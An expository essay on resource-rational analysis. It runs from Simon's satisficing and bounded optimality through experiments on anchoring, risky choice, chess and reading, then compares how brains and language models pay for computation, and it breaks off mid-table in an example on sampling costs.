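# Resource-rational analysis and the heuristics that artificial agents adopt

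## Heuristics, limited computation and the resource-rational idea

Resource-rational analysis is a method in cognitive science for explaining why minds think the way they do. A researcher assumes that thinking uses limited time, memory and attention, works out which procedure best balances good results against the use of those resources, and then checks whether people behave as though they used that procedure. The best procedure is often a heuristic, meaning one that ignores information or skips computation and still gives a usable answer. Psychologists developed the method to study people, but it can be applied to any system if a researcher can specify the system's task and the resources its operations use. An AI system's resource demands are very different from a brain's, so the same reasoning ought to predict different heuristics for it.

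### Simon's good-enough chooser

In the classical account of rational choice, a chooser must list every option, assign a value (a "utility") and a probability to each possible outcome, and take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people make complex choices this way, or even could. He proposed instead a chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory according to an aspiration level, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. This strategy is now called satisficing.

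Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above $15,000. Offers come one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so the seller could miss a buyer who would have paid $25,000 a week later. The threshold, or aspiration level, can change, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, which also keeps the seller from waiting forever. Chess illustrates how much work this saves. Simon made a rough count for two middle-game positions, where eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. A player who looked only for a clearly won position, rather than the best move, could examine fewer than 100 of them.

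In an appendix, Simon worked out the optimal way to sell the house. Each day's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices from the next day on. The calculation runs backwards from the last day. To take an invented example, suppose that one offer comes each day for three days, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the house must be sold on the third day. Waiting for the third day is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Reaching the second day with that policy is worth $16,250 (half the time an offer averaging $17,500, half the time a wait worth $15,000), so the first day's acceptance price should be $16,250. The arithmetic is short, but it requires the full probability distribution of future offers, which hardly any seller has. Simon's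 seller instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

Simon concluded that one could define the best amount of searching if payoffs and search costs came in the same units, but that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs", a problem later work had to get around. His 1956 sequel shifted the focus from the chooser to the environment. The fit between a heuristic and the structure of its environment later became known as ecological rationality.

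### Heuristics as a source of error

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave heuristics their lasting reputation for causing errors. They described three: representativeness (judging how probable something is by how well it matches a type), availability (judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind) and anchoring (the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate). They granted that such rules are "quite useful" but spent most of the article on the errors. Their analogy was with eyesight, where people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which generally works but makes things seem too far away in haze and too close on a clear day.

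In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others were told the reverse. Bayes' rule, which combines prior odds with new evidence, implies that the odds of "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group for every sketch. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both even put the chance at about 50 per cent for "Dick", whose sketch (thirty, married, able, well liked) contained nothing relevant to either profession.

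Results like this one are cognitive biases, systematic departures of judgments from a stated norm such as logic, probability theory or expected utility. The norm takes no account of the computation needed to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1969 passage in which Tversky allows that a method of choice that breaks a standard axiom may still be the better one, given the difficulty of evaluating the options. So a bias alone doesn't prove that a mind is badly designed. But limited computation doesn't obviously excuse every bias. When participants had no sketch, they correctly gave the stated proportion, 70 or 30 per cent. Doing the same for Dick would have been easiest, but they did something more elaborate and worse. To explain that answer by the effort of thinking, one has to say why the sketch was hard to ignore.

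### Bounded optimality, an idea from AI

Including the effort of thinking in the theory is awkward. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also quotes, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the classical theory, this person should compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be repaired by including that cost, but suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. The difficulty is that deciding how long to think also takes thought, often more than the original problem did.

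AI researchers faced this problem in practice because their programs had to act before they had finished computing. When Eric Horvitz wrote *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he was working with physicians on programs for medical decisions. Exact probability calculations over many interdependent symptoms and diseases can take impossibly long in the worst case, and in intensive care a late recommendation may be useless. Horvitz therefore divided the value of a computation into the benefit of better information and the burden of obtaining it, mainly delay. When delay does enough harm, a rough method known to be suboptimal can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. Horvitz wrote that limited resources can lead even the strictest formalists to admire heuristics.

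Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), turned this into a definition that escapes Savage's regress. They credit Horvitz with an early use of the term "bounded optimality". Their move was to stop asking for the best action, or the best train of thought before an action, and to ask for the best program. Take a machine $M$, the set $L_M$ of all programs that can run on it, and the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it will face. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in $L_M$ gets a higher expected value $V$:

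$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run. A chess program that searched until it found the perfect move might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time. But among the programs that fit in an ordinary computer's memory, at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. The definition makes sense even if nobody knows which one it is. The regress stops because a designer can choose the program beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to choose it while the clock runs.

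The best program depends on the hardware, as a small example from Russell and Subramanian's paper shows. One procedure gives answers of quality 0.5 in 5 seconds, and another gives answers of quality 0.7 in 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. If the agent can run only one procedure, it should choose the faster one, which finishes in time with probability 0.5 and has an expected value of 0.25. The slower one finishes in time with probability 0.3 and has an expected value of 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, with the same task and deadline, the expected values become 0.375 and 0.455, so the agent should choose the slower procedure.

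### The formula, term by term

Psychologists took this over openly. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, write that AI researchers had already developed the theory of rationality that psychology needed, and they apply it to the brain. Defining the best possible mind over a whole lifetime would be hopeless to compute, so they cut life into episodes and define the best heuristic for one decision or inference:

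$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)]$$

Here $h$ is a heuristic and $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that the brain $B$ can execute. The first expectation is the average utility $u$ of the judgment or decision the heuristic produces, given the environment and what the person has observed and already believes. The second is the average cost of running the heuristic. That cost depends on how long the heuristic takes ($t_h$), the mental resources it uses or blocks while it runs ($\rho$), and what a unit of those resources would have gained elsewhere ($\lambda$). $\lambda$ is an opportunity cost. For example, attention used to choose a sandwich is unavailable for crossing the road. A mind or a program is resource-rational when it uses $h^*$.

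The resource-rational standard is stricter than Simon's. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Rahul Bhui, Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman (2021) say that judgment should be optimal under its constraints, "rather than merely feasible". Satisficing can still be optimal, but this has to be shown by calculation. It is provably optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources, provided the aspiration level adapts.

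Simon objected that organisms don't know their own costs. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the formula, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it for them. A person facing a decision uses the resulting rule. This reply is only as good as those processes, which are themselves limited and draw on experience of only part of the world. Lieder and Griffiths therefore add a weaker version of the formula, which averages over the environments that are plausible given the available experience instead of using the true one. They don't expect people to match even that version perfectly.

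### The method and the claim about people

*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) sets out the method in four steps, which Lieder and Griffiths later expanded to five. For example, the method can be applied to repeated choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often.

1. **Function.** State the problem and its ideal solution. For the levers, the ideal is always to pull the one that is more likely to pay.
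2. **Architecture and costs.** Assume a set of basic operations and a price for each. Suppose the mind can imagine one possible outcome at a time, and each imagined outcome takes a moment.
3. **Derivation.** Find the procedure that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost. As imagined outcomes get more expensive, the best number of them falls, in the end to one. A chooser who goes by a single imagined outcome will pull each lever about as often as it pays.
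4. **Comparison with data.** People and other animals do often spread their choices in roughly this way, a habit that looks plainly irrational if thinking is free.
5. **Revision.** Where the prediction fails, change the assumed problem or the assumed costs and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

The third step separates resource-rational analysis from ordinary storytelling about adaptation, because the theorist has to derive the heuristic rather than pick it. A sceptic will look first at the fifth step, since a researcher who may keep revising the costs could perhaps make almost any behaviour come out optimal. This objection needs fuller discussion once there are AI systems to compare.

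Researchers can use resource-rational analysis without believing that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths say it is "too early to know" whether they are, and describe resource rationality as a methodological device for turning assumptions about the resources that thinking uses into exact models. They allow a researcher to end an analysis while people still fall well short of its prediction, as long as the constraints have been modelled with reasonable care. They report one such case in simple perceptual decisions, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, where people gather more evidence than they would under the policy that earns the most reward per second. The analysis is still useful there because it gives the size and direction of the gap. Studies of anchoring and planning are a harder test of whether people are resource-rational.

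### How a language model works

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as a way of modelling cognition "whether human or artificial". For an artificial agent, the second step, which covers architecture and costs, requires some idea of what the machine does. Language models are the most important systems here.

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second calculation then transforms the list at each position separately. The hardware can process all the positions of an input at once, but the layers have to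 run in order because each one uses the output of the one below. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces the next-token probabilities.

Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 on both "2 + 2 =" and the first token of its answer to a hard chess problem. The number of layers therefore limits the model's serial time in a single pass, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another however much hardware is available. To produce a longer text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents and its own output so far.

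Such a model gets its abilities in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. After pretraining alone, the model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer, using requests paired with good responses.

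Many current models also write reasoning tokens, pieces of text that come before the answer. Each token goes back into the input and gives the model another forward pass, so 500 reasoning tokens allow the 80-layer model a chain of up to 40,000 layers before the answer begins. Models trained to work this way are called reasoning models. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. Users can often request a thinking budget, a ceiling or effort level for the reasoning tokens, though the model may use a different amount.

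Models that use reasoning tokens think more about some questions than others, which raises the question of whether they allocate that computation well. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) frames the extra computation as adaptive resource rationality. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models sets of problems to solve under one shared budget, so effort on one problem left less for the rest. The models were evidently better at spreading effort widely than at moving it to where it was most useful. Five did substantive work on more than half of the problems, but only one of the six scored above 50 per cent on the benchmark's measure of resource-rational updating, which counts changes of strategy that respond to new evidence and to the remaining budget.

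### Two meanings of "shortcut"

AI researchers use the word "shortcut" for two different things. One is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them does well on cows in fields but fails on a cow on a beach.

A parallel shortcut is a way to compute the result of a long step-by-step process in far fewer serial steps. For example, a person adding 1,024 numbers with a pencil does 1,023 additions, one at a time. A machine with enough parallel hardware can add all 512 pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The answer is exact for any numbers. The machine still uses every number and performs all 1,023 additions, so this isn't a heuristic by the definition used here. It only reduces the number of serial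 steps. That helps a system with a fixed number of layers a great deal, but does very little for a person who can do only one addition at a time.

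## How well the framework explains human shortcuts

People do much of their deliberate thinking one step at a time, so they can save effort by stopping early. Anchoring may be an example. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. This does not explain why people would stop adjusting too soon.

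### Anchoring as a decision to stop

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argued that stopping so soon can be the best use of limited time. Their model borrows a technique that statisticians use to explore a range of plausible values by small random steps. In its full form it works as follows:

1. The estimate starts at the anchor.
2. The mind considers a small random change, up or down.
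3. If the new value is more plausible, given what the person knows, the mind adopts it. If the new value is less plausible, the mind adopts it only sometimes, with a probability equal to the new value's plausibility divided by the old one's.
4. After a certain number of steps, the person reports the current value.

With enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, gives an example in which 250 steps wipe out the anchor's influence. But steps take time, and the best number of them, $t^*$, is the one that minimises the expected cost of error plus the cost of time:

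$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(x, \hat{x}_t)] + \gamma t$$

Here $x$ is the true value, $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each step. Each step removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining error, so later steps reduce the error by less, while the penalty stays the same. It is best to stop when another step would, on average, reduce the error by less than the penalty. The model assumes that people have already settled on a number of steps that suits this kind of problem, so they don't check after every step whether to stop.

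In a simplified, invented example, a person's estimate starts at an anchor 16 minutes away from the value that their knowledge supports, and each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance. The person loses 1 point per minute of error and 1.5 points per step. The first three steps reduce the error penalty by 8, 4 and 2 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 1, so the person should stop after three, with the estimate still 2 minutes too close to the anchor. If the step penalty is 3 points, the person should stop after two steps, and 4 minutes of bias remain. If the step penalty stays at 1.5 points but the error penalty doubles, the person should take four steps, and 1 minute remains. So the model predicts more anchoring when the penalty for time is higher and less when the penalty for errors is higher.

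Lieder and his collaborators first compared the model with published experiments, and Lieder reports that simulations reproduced the effects of time pressure, alcohol, knowledge and distraction, among others. Much of this is weak evidence, because the modellers estimated the penalty for each step of adjustment from the same data, and the fitted number of steps ranged from 5 to 1,000. The model's account of payment for accuracy is more impressive. Earlier researchers had found that payment reduced anchoring when people thought of the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it. For questions where people thought of their own anchor, the best-fitting step counts were 5 without payment and 9 with it. The modellers then applied those counts to questions with a supplied anchor, and with either count the model adjusted about 44 per cent of the way to the correct answer. People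 knew less about the quantities in those questions, so extra steps went in the wrong direction almost as often as the right one.

### Putting a price on time and error

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the new predictions by controlling the penalties for time and error. Online participants predicted when a commuter would catch a bus, using the timetable and ten past departure times. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second taken, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither. Everyone made 20 predictions in each of the four conditions.

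In the first experiment, 24 participants (after exclusions) had to find their own starting point. In the second, 43 participants first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. The researchers measured how strongly the predictions followed the true departure times. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the predictions followed them completely, and 0 per cent that they stayed at the anchor.

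| Charges | Adjustment from own starting point | Adjustment from supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time and error | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both charges had the predicted effect in both experiments. The overall level of adjustment is harder to interpret because the researchers drew each departure time at random. Even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too late for early buses and too early for late ones, and so would have scored below 100 per cent. The differences between rows are better evidence, but they don't show that people adjust in small steps, because participants who ignored the evidence on some hurried rounds could have produced the same pattern. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that two levels of each charge are too few to distinguish gradual adjustment from a switch between a fast and a slow way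 of estimating.

Awkwardly, people in the second experiment don't seem to have simply started their predictions from the time they had just read. The high and low anchors were one bus interval apart, which was 20 minutes in the researchers' example, but the starting points inferred from people's answers were only about 3 minutes apart, at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes. The anchors did move the predictions, by about 2 minutes on average.

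Later evidence is less favourable. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (December 2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reported four studies with 898 participants. They could not confirm that giving people less time draws their estimates closer to the anchor. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers so that people could respond faster, anchoring disappeared. They were testing a model in which adjustment goes in only one direction, whereas Lieder's allows steps both ways, but both models predict an effect of time. A defender could reply that a deadline changes nothing if people would have stopped adjusting before it anyway. But Röseler and colleagues also cite a 2022 replication, led by Röseler, in which neither distraction nor a warning about the bias changed anchoring, although Lieder's simulations had reproduced both effects. The case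 for anchoring as a rational saving of time therefore rests largely on the two bus experiments and is weaker than it looked in 2018.

Lieder has a similar explanation for availability. If a person can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding, it makes sense to imagine the ones that matter most. In his model, people should think of an outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility lies from the average, so a rare disaster gets more attention than its probability alone would justify. As the model predicts, people overestimated the frequency of events more when they rated those events as more extreme. Other errors are harder to explain as ways of saving effort. People sometimes hold a belief that is central to their identity more strongly after seeing evidence against it, although leaving the belief alone would take less effort.

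### Searching for the best rule in risky choice

Anchoring was already a known heuristic when Lieder and his collaborators asked whether it was worth using. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) instead had a computer search for the best strategies and then looked for them in people. Their participants chose between six gambles, each with a payoff that depended on which of four outcomes occurred. Participants could see the probability of each outcome, but all 24 payoffs started hidden, and they had to click on a payoff to see it, usually for a fee. The fee gives information a known price, though the effort of thinking about that information is still unknown, and the clicks leave a record of each participant's strategy.

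At every point the player can click again or stop and take the gamble that looks best. Krueger and colleagues treated this as a decision problem in its own right and used reinforcement learning to approximate the policy with the highest winnings after fees. They did so for fifty versions of the game, with different stakes, different fees and different spreads of probability across the four outcomes. Then 2,368 people played, about 47 in each version, for 20 rounds each. The computer's clicks fell into four patterns, two of which psychologists already knew:

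- Take-the-best looks only at what each gamble pays under the most probable outcome, and picks the highest.
- The weighted-additive strategy looks at nearly everything and works out the expected payoffs. It ignores so little that it hardly counts as a heuristic.
- SAT-TTB, a new one, looks at payoffs under the most probable outcome one at a time and takes the first gamble that is good enough. It combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing.
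- SAT-TTB+, also new, starts with the most probable outcome and then checks the second most probable one for the most promising gambles.

In Lieder's numerical example of SAT-TTB, looking at a payoff costs 1 cent, no gamble pays more than 25 cents, and one outcome is much more probable than the rest. The best policy is then to take the first gamble that pays about 16 cents or more under that outcome.

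People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the computer did. When fees rose, they used SAT-TTB more and both take-the-best and SAT-TTB+ less. When stakes rose, they moved from SAT-TTB to SAT-TTB+, and they used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more probable than the others. But when looking was free, the computer usually looked at nearly everything, while people were more likely to use SAT-TTB+. When the outcomes had similar probabilities, the computer most often used SAT-TTB+, while people often picked a gamble without looking at anything, which the computer never did.

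People earned 57.1 per cent as many points as the computer and made 3.8 fewer clicks per round. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63.0 per cent of the gap in points to using the wrong strategy for the round, and more than half of that to betting without looking at any payoffs. Another 23.0 per cent could come from demands on people that the model left out, such as the effort of clicking and reading, if people were responding to those demands in the best way. Carrying out the right strategy poorly accounts for 7.2 per cent, and making poor use of the payoffs they had seen accounts for 6.8 per cent.

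Resource-rational analysis is much better at predicting which strategies people have than whether they will use the right one. Including the effort of choosing a strategy in the analysis would make blind gambling seem less irrational, but researchers would then have to measure that effort independently.

Part of the answer may be that people need time to learn. Lieder describes three experiments that support Lieder and Griffiths's view that experience helps to supply good heuristics. People who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less. People also learned to pick strategies that suited the task. But practice alone can still leave people with more to learn. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) built a computer tutor that used the resource-rational strategy to give people feedback on how they planned. Practice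 with the tutor improved their planning significantly more than practice without feedback, and the benefit carried over to harder problems.

### Thinking time in chess

In these experiments the researcher decides how much participants lose by deliberating more, and most participants are new to the task. Online chess has experienced players, and researchers can measure how much using time hurts them, since a player whose clock runs out loses. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games played in 2019 on the website Lichess.

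The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player stood to gain by thinking in each position. They compared the move Stockfish picked after looking one move ahead with the move it picked after searching 15 moves deep. The benefit of thinking was the difference between the two moves in the probability of winning, as judged by the deep search. It was zero if both searches led to the same move, and large if, for example, the quick search picked taking a pawn with the queen but the deep search showed that this would let the opponent force checkmate.

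Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more beneficial. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.7 seconds in games with one minute per player, and by about 6.7 seconds in games with ten. Stronger players showed the pattern somewhat more clearly. Players can't know the actual benefit of thinking in advance, and the fit improved when Russek and colleagues replaced it with the benefit a player could expect under uncertainty. Players spent more time when the expected benefit was high, even if the first move was in fact the best one.

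The researchers then measured how much losing a second lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often people won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Losing a few seconds matters little with plenty of time on the clock and much more when time has nearly run out. They used these measurements to work out how long a player should be willing to think. The resulting curve had the same general shape as the players' behaviour, with thinking time rising less and less steeply as the benefit grew.

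This doesn't mean that players think for the right number of seconds, because the comparison is only of shapes and the simulated thinking times depend on a scaling factor that the researchers chose. Hard positions might also take longer to work through whether or not the player has judged the extra time worthwhile. Under the derived policy, players should have sped up steadily as their clocks ran down, but their slowest moves came in the middle of the game. They also played at different speeds in different formats, even with the same time left, a similar position and the same benefit from thinking. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each format and reuse it, which would itself be a heuristic that takes little computation.

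### Reading against the clock

Readers make similar decisions several times a second, mostly without deliberation. They can look at the next word, skip it or go back to an earlier one. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, built a simulated reader with three levels of control. The top level picks a sentence, the middle level picks a word in it, and the bottom level picks which letters to look at. Each level has limited memory and access to only part of the text. Reinforcement learning trained all three to maximise understanding while minimising time and eye movements. The model had no built-in rule for skipping predictable words, but it learned to skip them because looking at them added little.

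Bai and colleagues also recorded people reading English texts under time limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, and gave the model the same limits. The last two columns show the average change with each extra 30 seconds.

| Measure | People, 30 seconds | People, 90 seconds | Change, people | Change, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 191 | 166 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
| Skipping rate | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.041 | −0.033 |
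| Rate of looking back | 0.32 | 0.59 | +0.136 | +0.123 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.59 | 0.83 | +0.117 | +0.156 |
| Free recall | 0.64 | 0.73 | +0.038 | +0.070 |

The model matches people's eye movements closely and their comprehension scores less closely, and its improvement in recall was not statistically significant. Bai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9999 between people and model, but this overstates the fit. The calculation pools reading speeds of well over 100 with rates between 0 and 1, so almost any model that reads at about the right speed will score highly. The researchers also built time-sensitive terms into the reward for the timed task, so the model's response to time pressure doesn't follow from the general cost of reading alone. The results describe the average reader, and individual readers may make quite different trade-offs.

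A more informative test was to change one resource and keep the goal. Bai and colleagues gave a version of the model unlimited memory, so that it stored everything it had read. It answered 85.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent for people. It also had much less need to reread, and its rate of looking back fell to 0.07, compared with 0.46 for people.

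## How costs differ between brains and AI systems, and what that predicts

Giving the simulated reader unlimited memory changed only one resource. AI systems differ from people in several resources at once and don't have the advantage in all of them, so working out which shortcuts they should use takes some care.

### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to three limits. People have limited time, so they must learn everything from far less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. The limits make one another worse, because a person who is short of time can't add a second brain or easily borrow someone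 else's, the way an engineer can use more computers.

Griffiths argues that limits on time, computation and communication each produce familiar human traits. Limited time favours learning from few examples, which requires strong expectations about the world before seeing any evidence. An ancestor who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Limited computation favours breaking a problem into parts and reusing old solutions. Limited communication favours language, writing and teaching, which let people pool what they have learned.

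AI systems can avoid all three limits. Griffiths's example for data was GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose training text contained more than 400 billion tokens, roughly what one person would say in 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Developers can also train one system on experience that many copies gather at once, then copy the result. Griffiths therefore expects that such systems may lack some human traits without being less intelligent.

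The Rubik's cube shows the difference. Computer analysis has established that it can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so practical solving programs combine smaller tables with search. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, more than twice as many as necessary, but their whole method fits in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

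Griffiths thinks intermediate goals in general result from limited computation. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. A program with enough computing power can choose a move for a slight advantage many turns later, without any intermediate goal.

Much of this explains traits that everyone already knew about, which is easier than predicting them. The argument is easier to test on machines, and Griffiths says when a machine should resemble a person. A space probe that has to act alone, with little power and a slow radio link to Earth, would face many of the same limits as a person and might develop similar traits. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI for Mathematics* that limited resources may also help mathematicians choose which problems to work on. An AI system with enough resources to try everything would have less reason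 to develop that judgement.

### What each resource costs

People and machines differ most obviously in working memory. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the two best-known estimates of how much people can hold in mind, Miller's seven items and Cowan's four chunks, or meaningful groups. The number varies with the material, from about eight digits down to one or two shaded cubes. When experimenters prevent silent rehearsal, people recall about three chunks, according to research described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. By comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. A context window is in some ways more like an open book than like working memory, though a model can use attention to bring in information from earlier text without turning back to reread it, as a person would have to.

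Serial speed is harder to compare. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, writes 52.8 tokens per second, or one every 19 milliseconds, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If it had 80 layers, each would take about a quarter of a millisecond. Griffiths (2019), in the talk *Humans*, guessed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could evaluate "maybe three different moves a second" against the computer Deep Blue. These figures can't be compared directly, because considering a chess move is a much bigger step than producing a token. Still, a model's individual steps are evidently fast, and the scarce resource is the number of steps it can take before it has to produce the next token.

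People look even slower when measured by how much information their actions carry. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits per second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The senses gather about a billion bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing to explain the lower figure. The choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it doesn't.

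The figure of 10 bits per second measures the speed of purposeful behaviour and is a poor guide to how much the brain computes. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> basic arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. If that is roughly right, people have plenty of parallel computation for seeing and moving, but can't direct much of it at a single deliberate problem. A language model can process every token of a long question at once, and a developer can run many copies of the model on the same question.

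Griffiths remarked in the same talk that Kasparov played on "the energy equivalent of a light bulb", while Deep Blue used far more. For today's models, prices are a better guide than energy use to what a user gives up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cache reads, which reuse text the system has already processed and stored, cost $0.20 per million tokens. For 20 cents, a user can have the model reuse a million stored tokens or write 5,000 new ones.

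Speed costs extra. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page lists a version that writes 84 tokens per second at $20 and $100 per million tokens of input and output, twice OpenAI's standard prices. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page puts the standard version at about 45 tokens per second. In the other direction, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page offers half price for work submitted in batches. All these prices include whatever profit the companies make, so they are only a rough guide to the underlying costs. But the pattern is clear enough. Stored text is cheap, new text is expensive because the model has to write it one token after another, and getting it sooner is more expensive still. (Tools such as web search have prices of their own.)

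The last difference is how easily learning can be copied. A developer can copy everything a trained model has learned by copying its files, whereas a person who has spent ten years learning a skill can teach it to someone else only slowly and incompletely.

### Who pays

The resource-rational formula subtracts the cost of thinking from its benefit, as if the same agent bore the cost and received the benefit. That is roughly true of an animal, which uses its own time and energy to think. In an AI system, the same computation can have one cost under the training objective, another for the developer and another for the user.

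The training objective is the score that training tries to improve. In pretraining, a model gains nothing by finding the answer early, because every forward pass uses all the layers. Reinforcement learning can penalize longer thinking, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries". *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes subtracting separate penalties for observation, action, computation and memory from an agent's reward. An agent trained this way would most closely match the one in the formula.

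Developers pay for the hardware and electricity. They respond by changing the machine itself, for example by building a model with fewer layers, and by setting prices for users. Users pay those prices, and they also lose time while waiting and suffer from mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, combine the user's costs into a reward for each question:

$$r = -(C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E E)$$

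$C$ is the price of the answer in dollars, $L$ is the waiting time, and $E$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. $\lambda_L$ is what the user would pay to avoid a unit of waiting, and $\lambda_E$ is what the user would pay to avoid a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson tested six models, some of them reasoning models, on difficult mathematics questions. When waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice if a mistake cost more than 1 cent. Changing only the price of waiting, to $10 a minute, raised this threshold a thousandfold, to $10. Newer models would give different thresholds.

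The user's costs affect the model only indirectly, for instance through the effort setting, which runs from low to max for GPT-6 Astra. A user who asks an easy question at the highest setting may get a long, needless chain of reasoning. This wastes the user's money, but it may be what training rewarded, so whether the reasoning is wasteful depends on whose costs are counted.

### How many guesses to take

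An invented example shows how much behaviour can change when only the cost of guessing changes. Suppose an agent can make several independent guesses, or samples, at a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.7, the majority decides the answer, and a correct answer is worth 1. The last two columns show the expected value after subtracting the cost of the samples.

| Samples | Chance of a correct answer | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.005 per sample |
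|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.812 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.875 |
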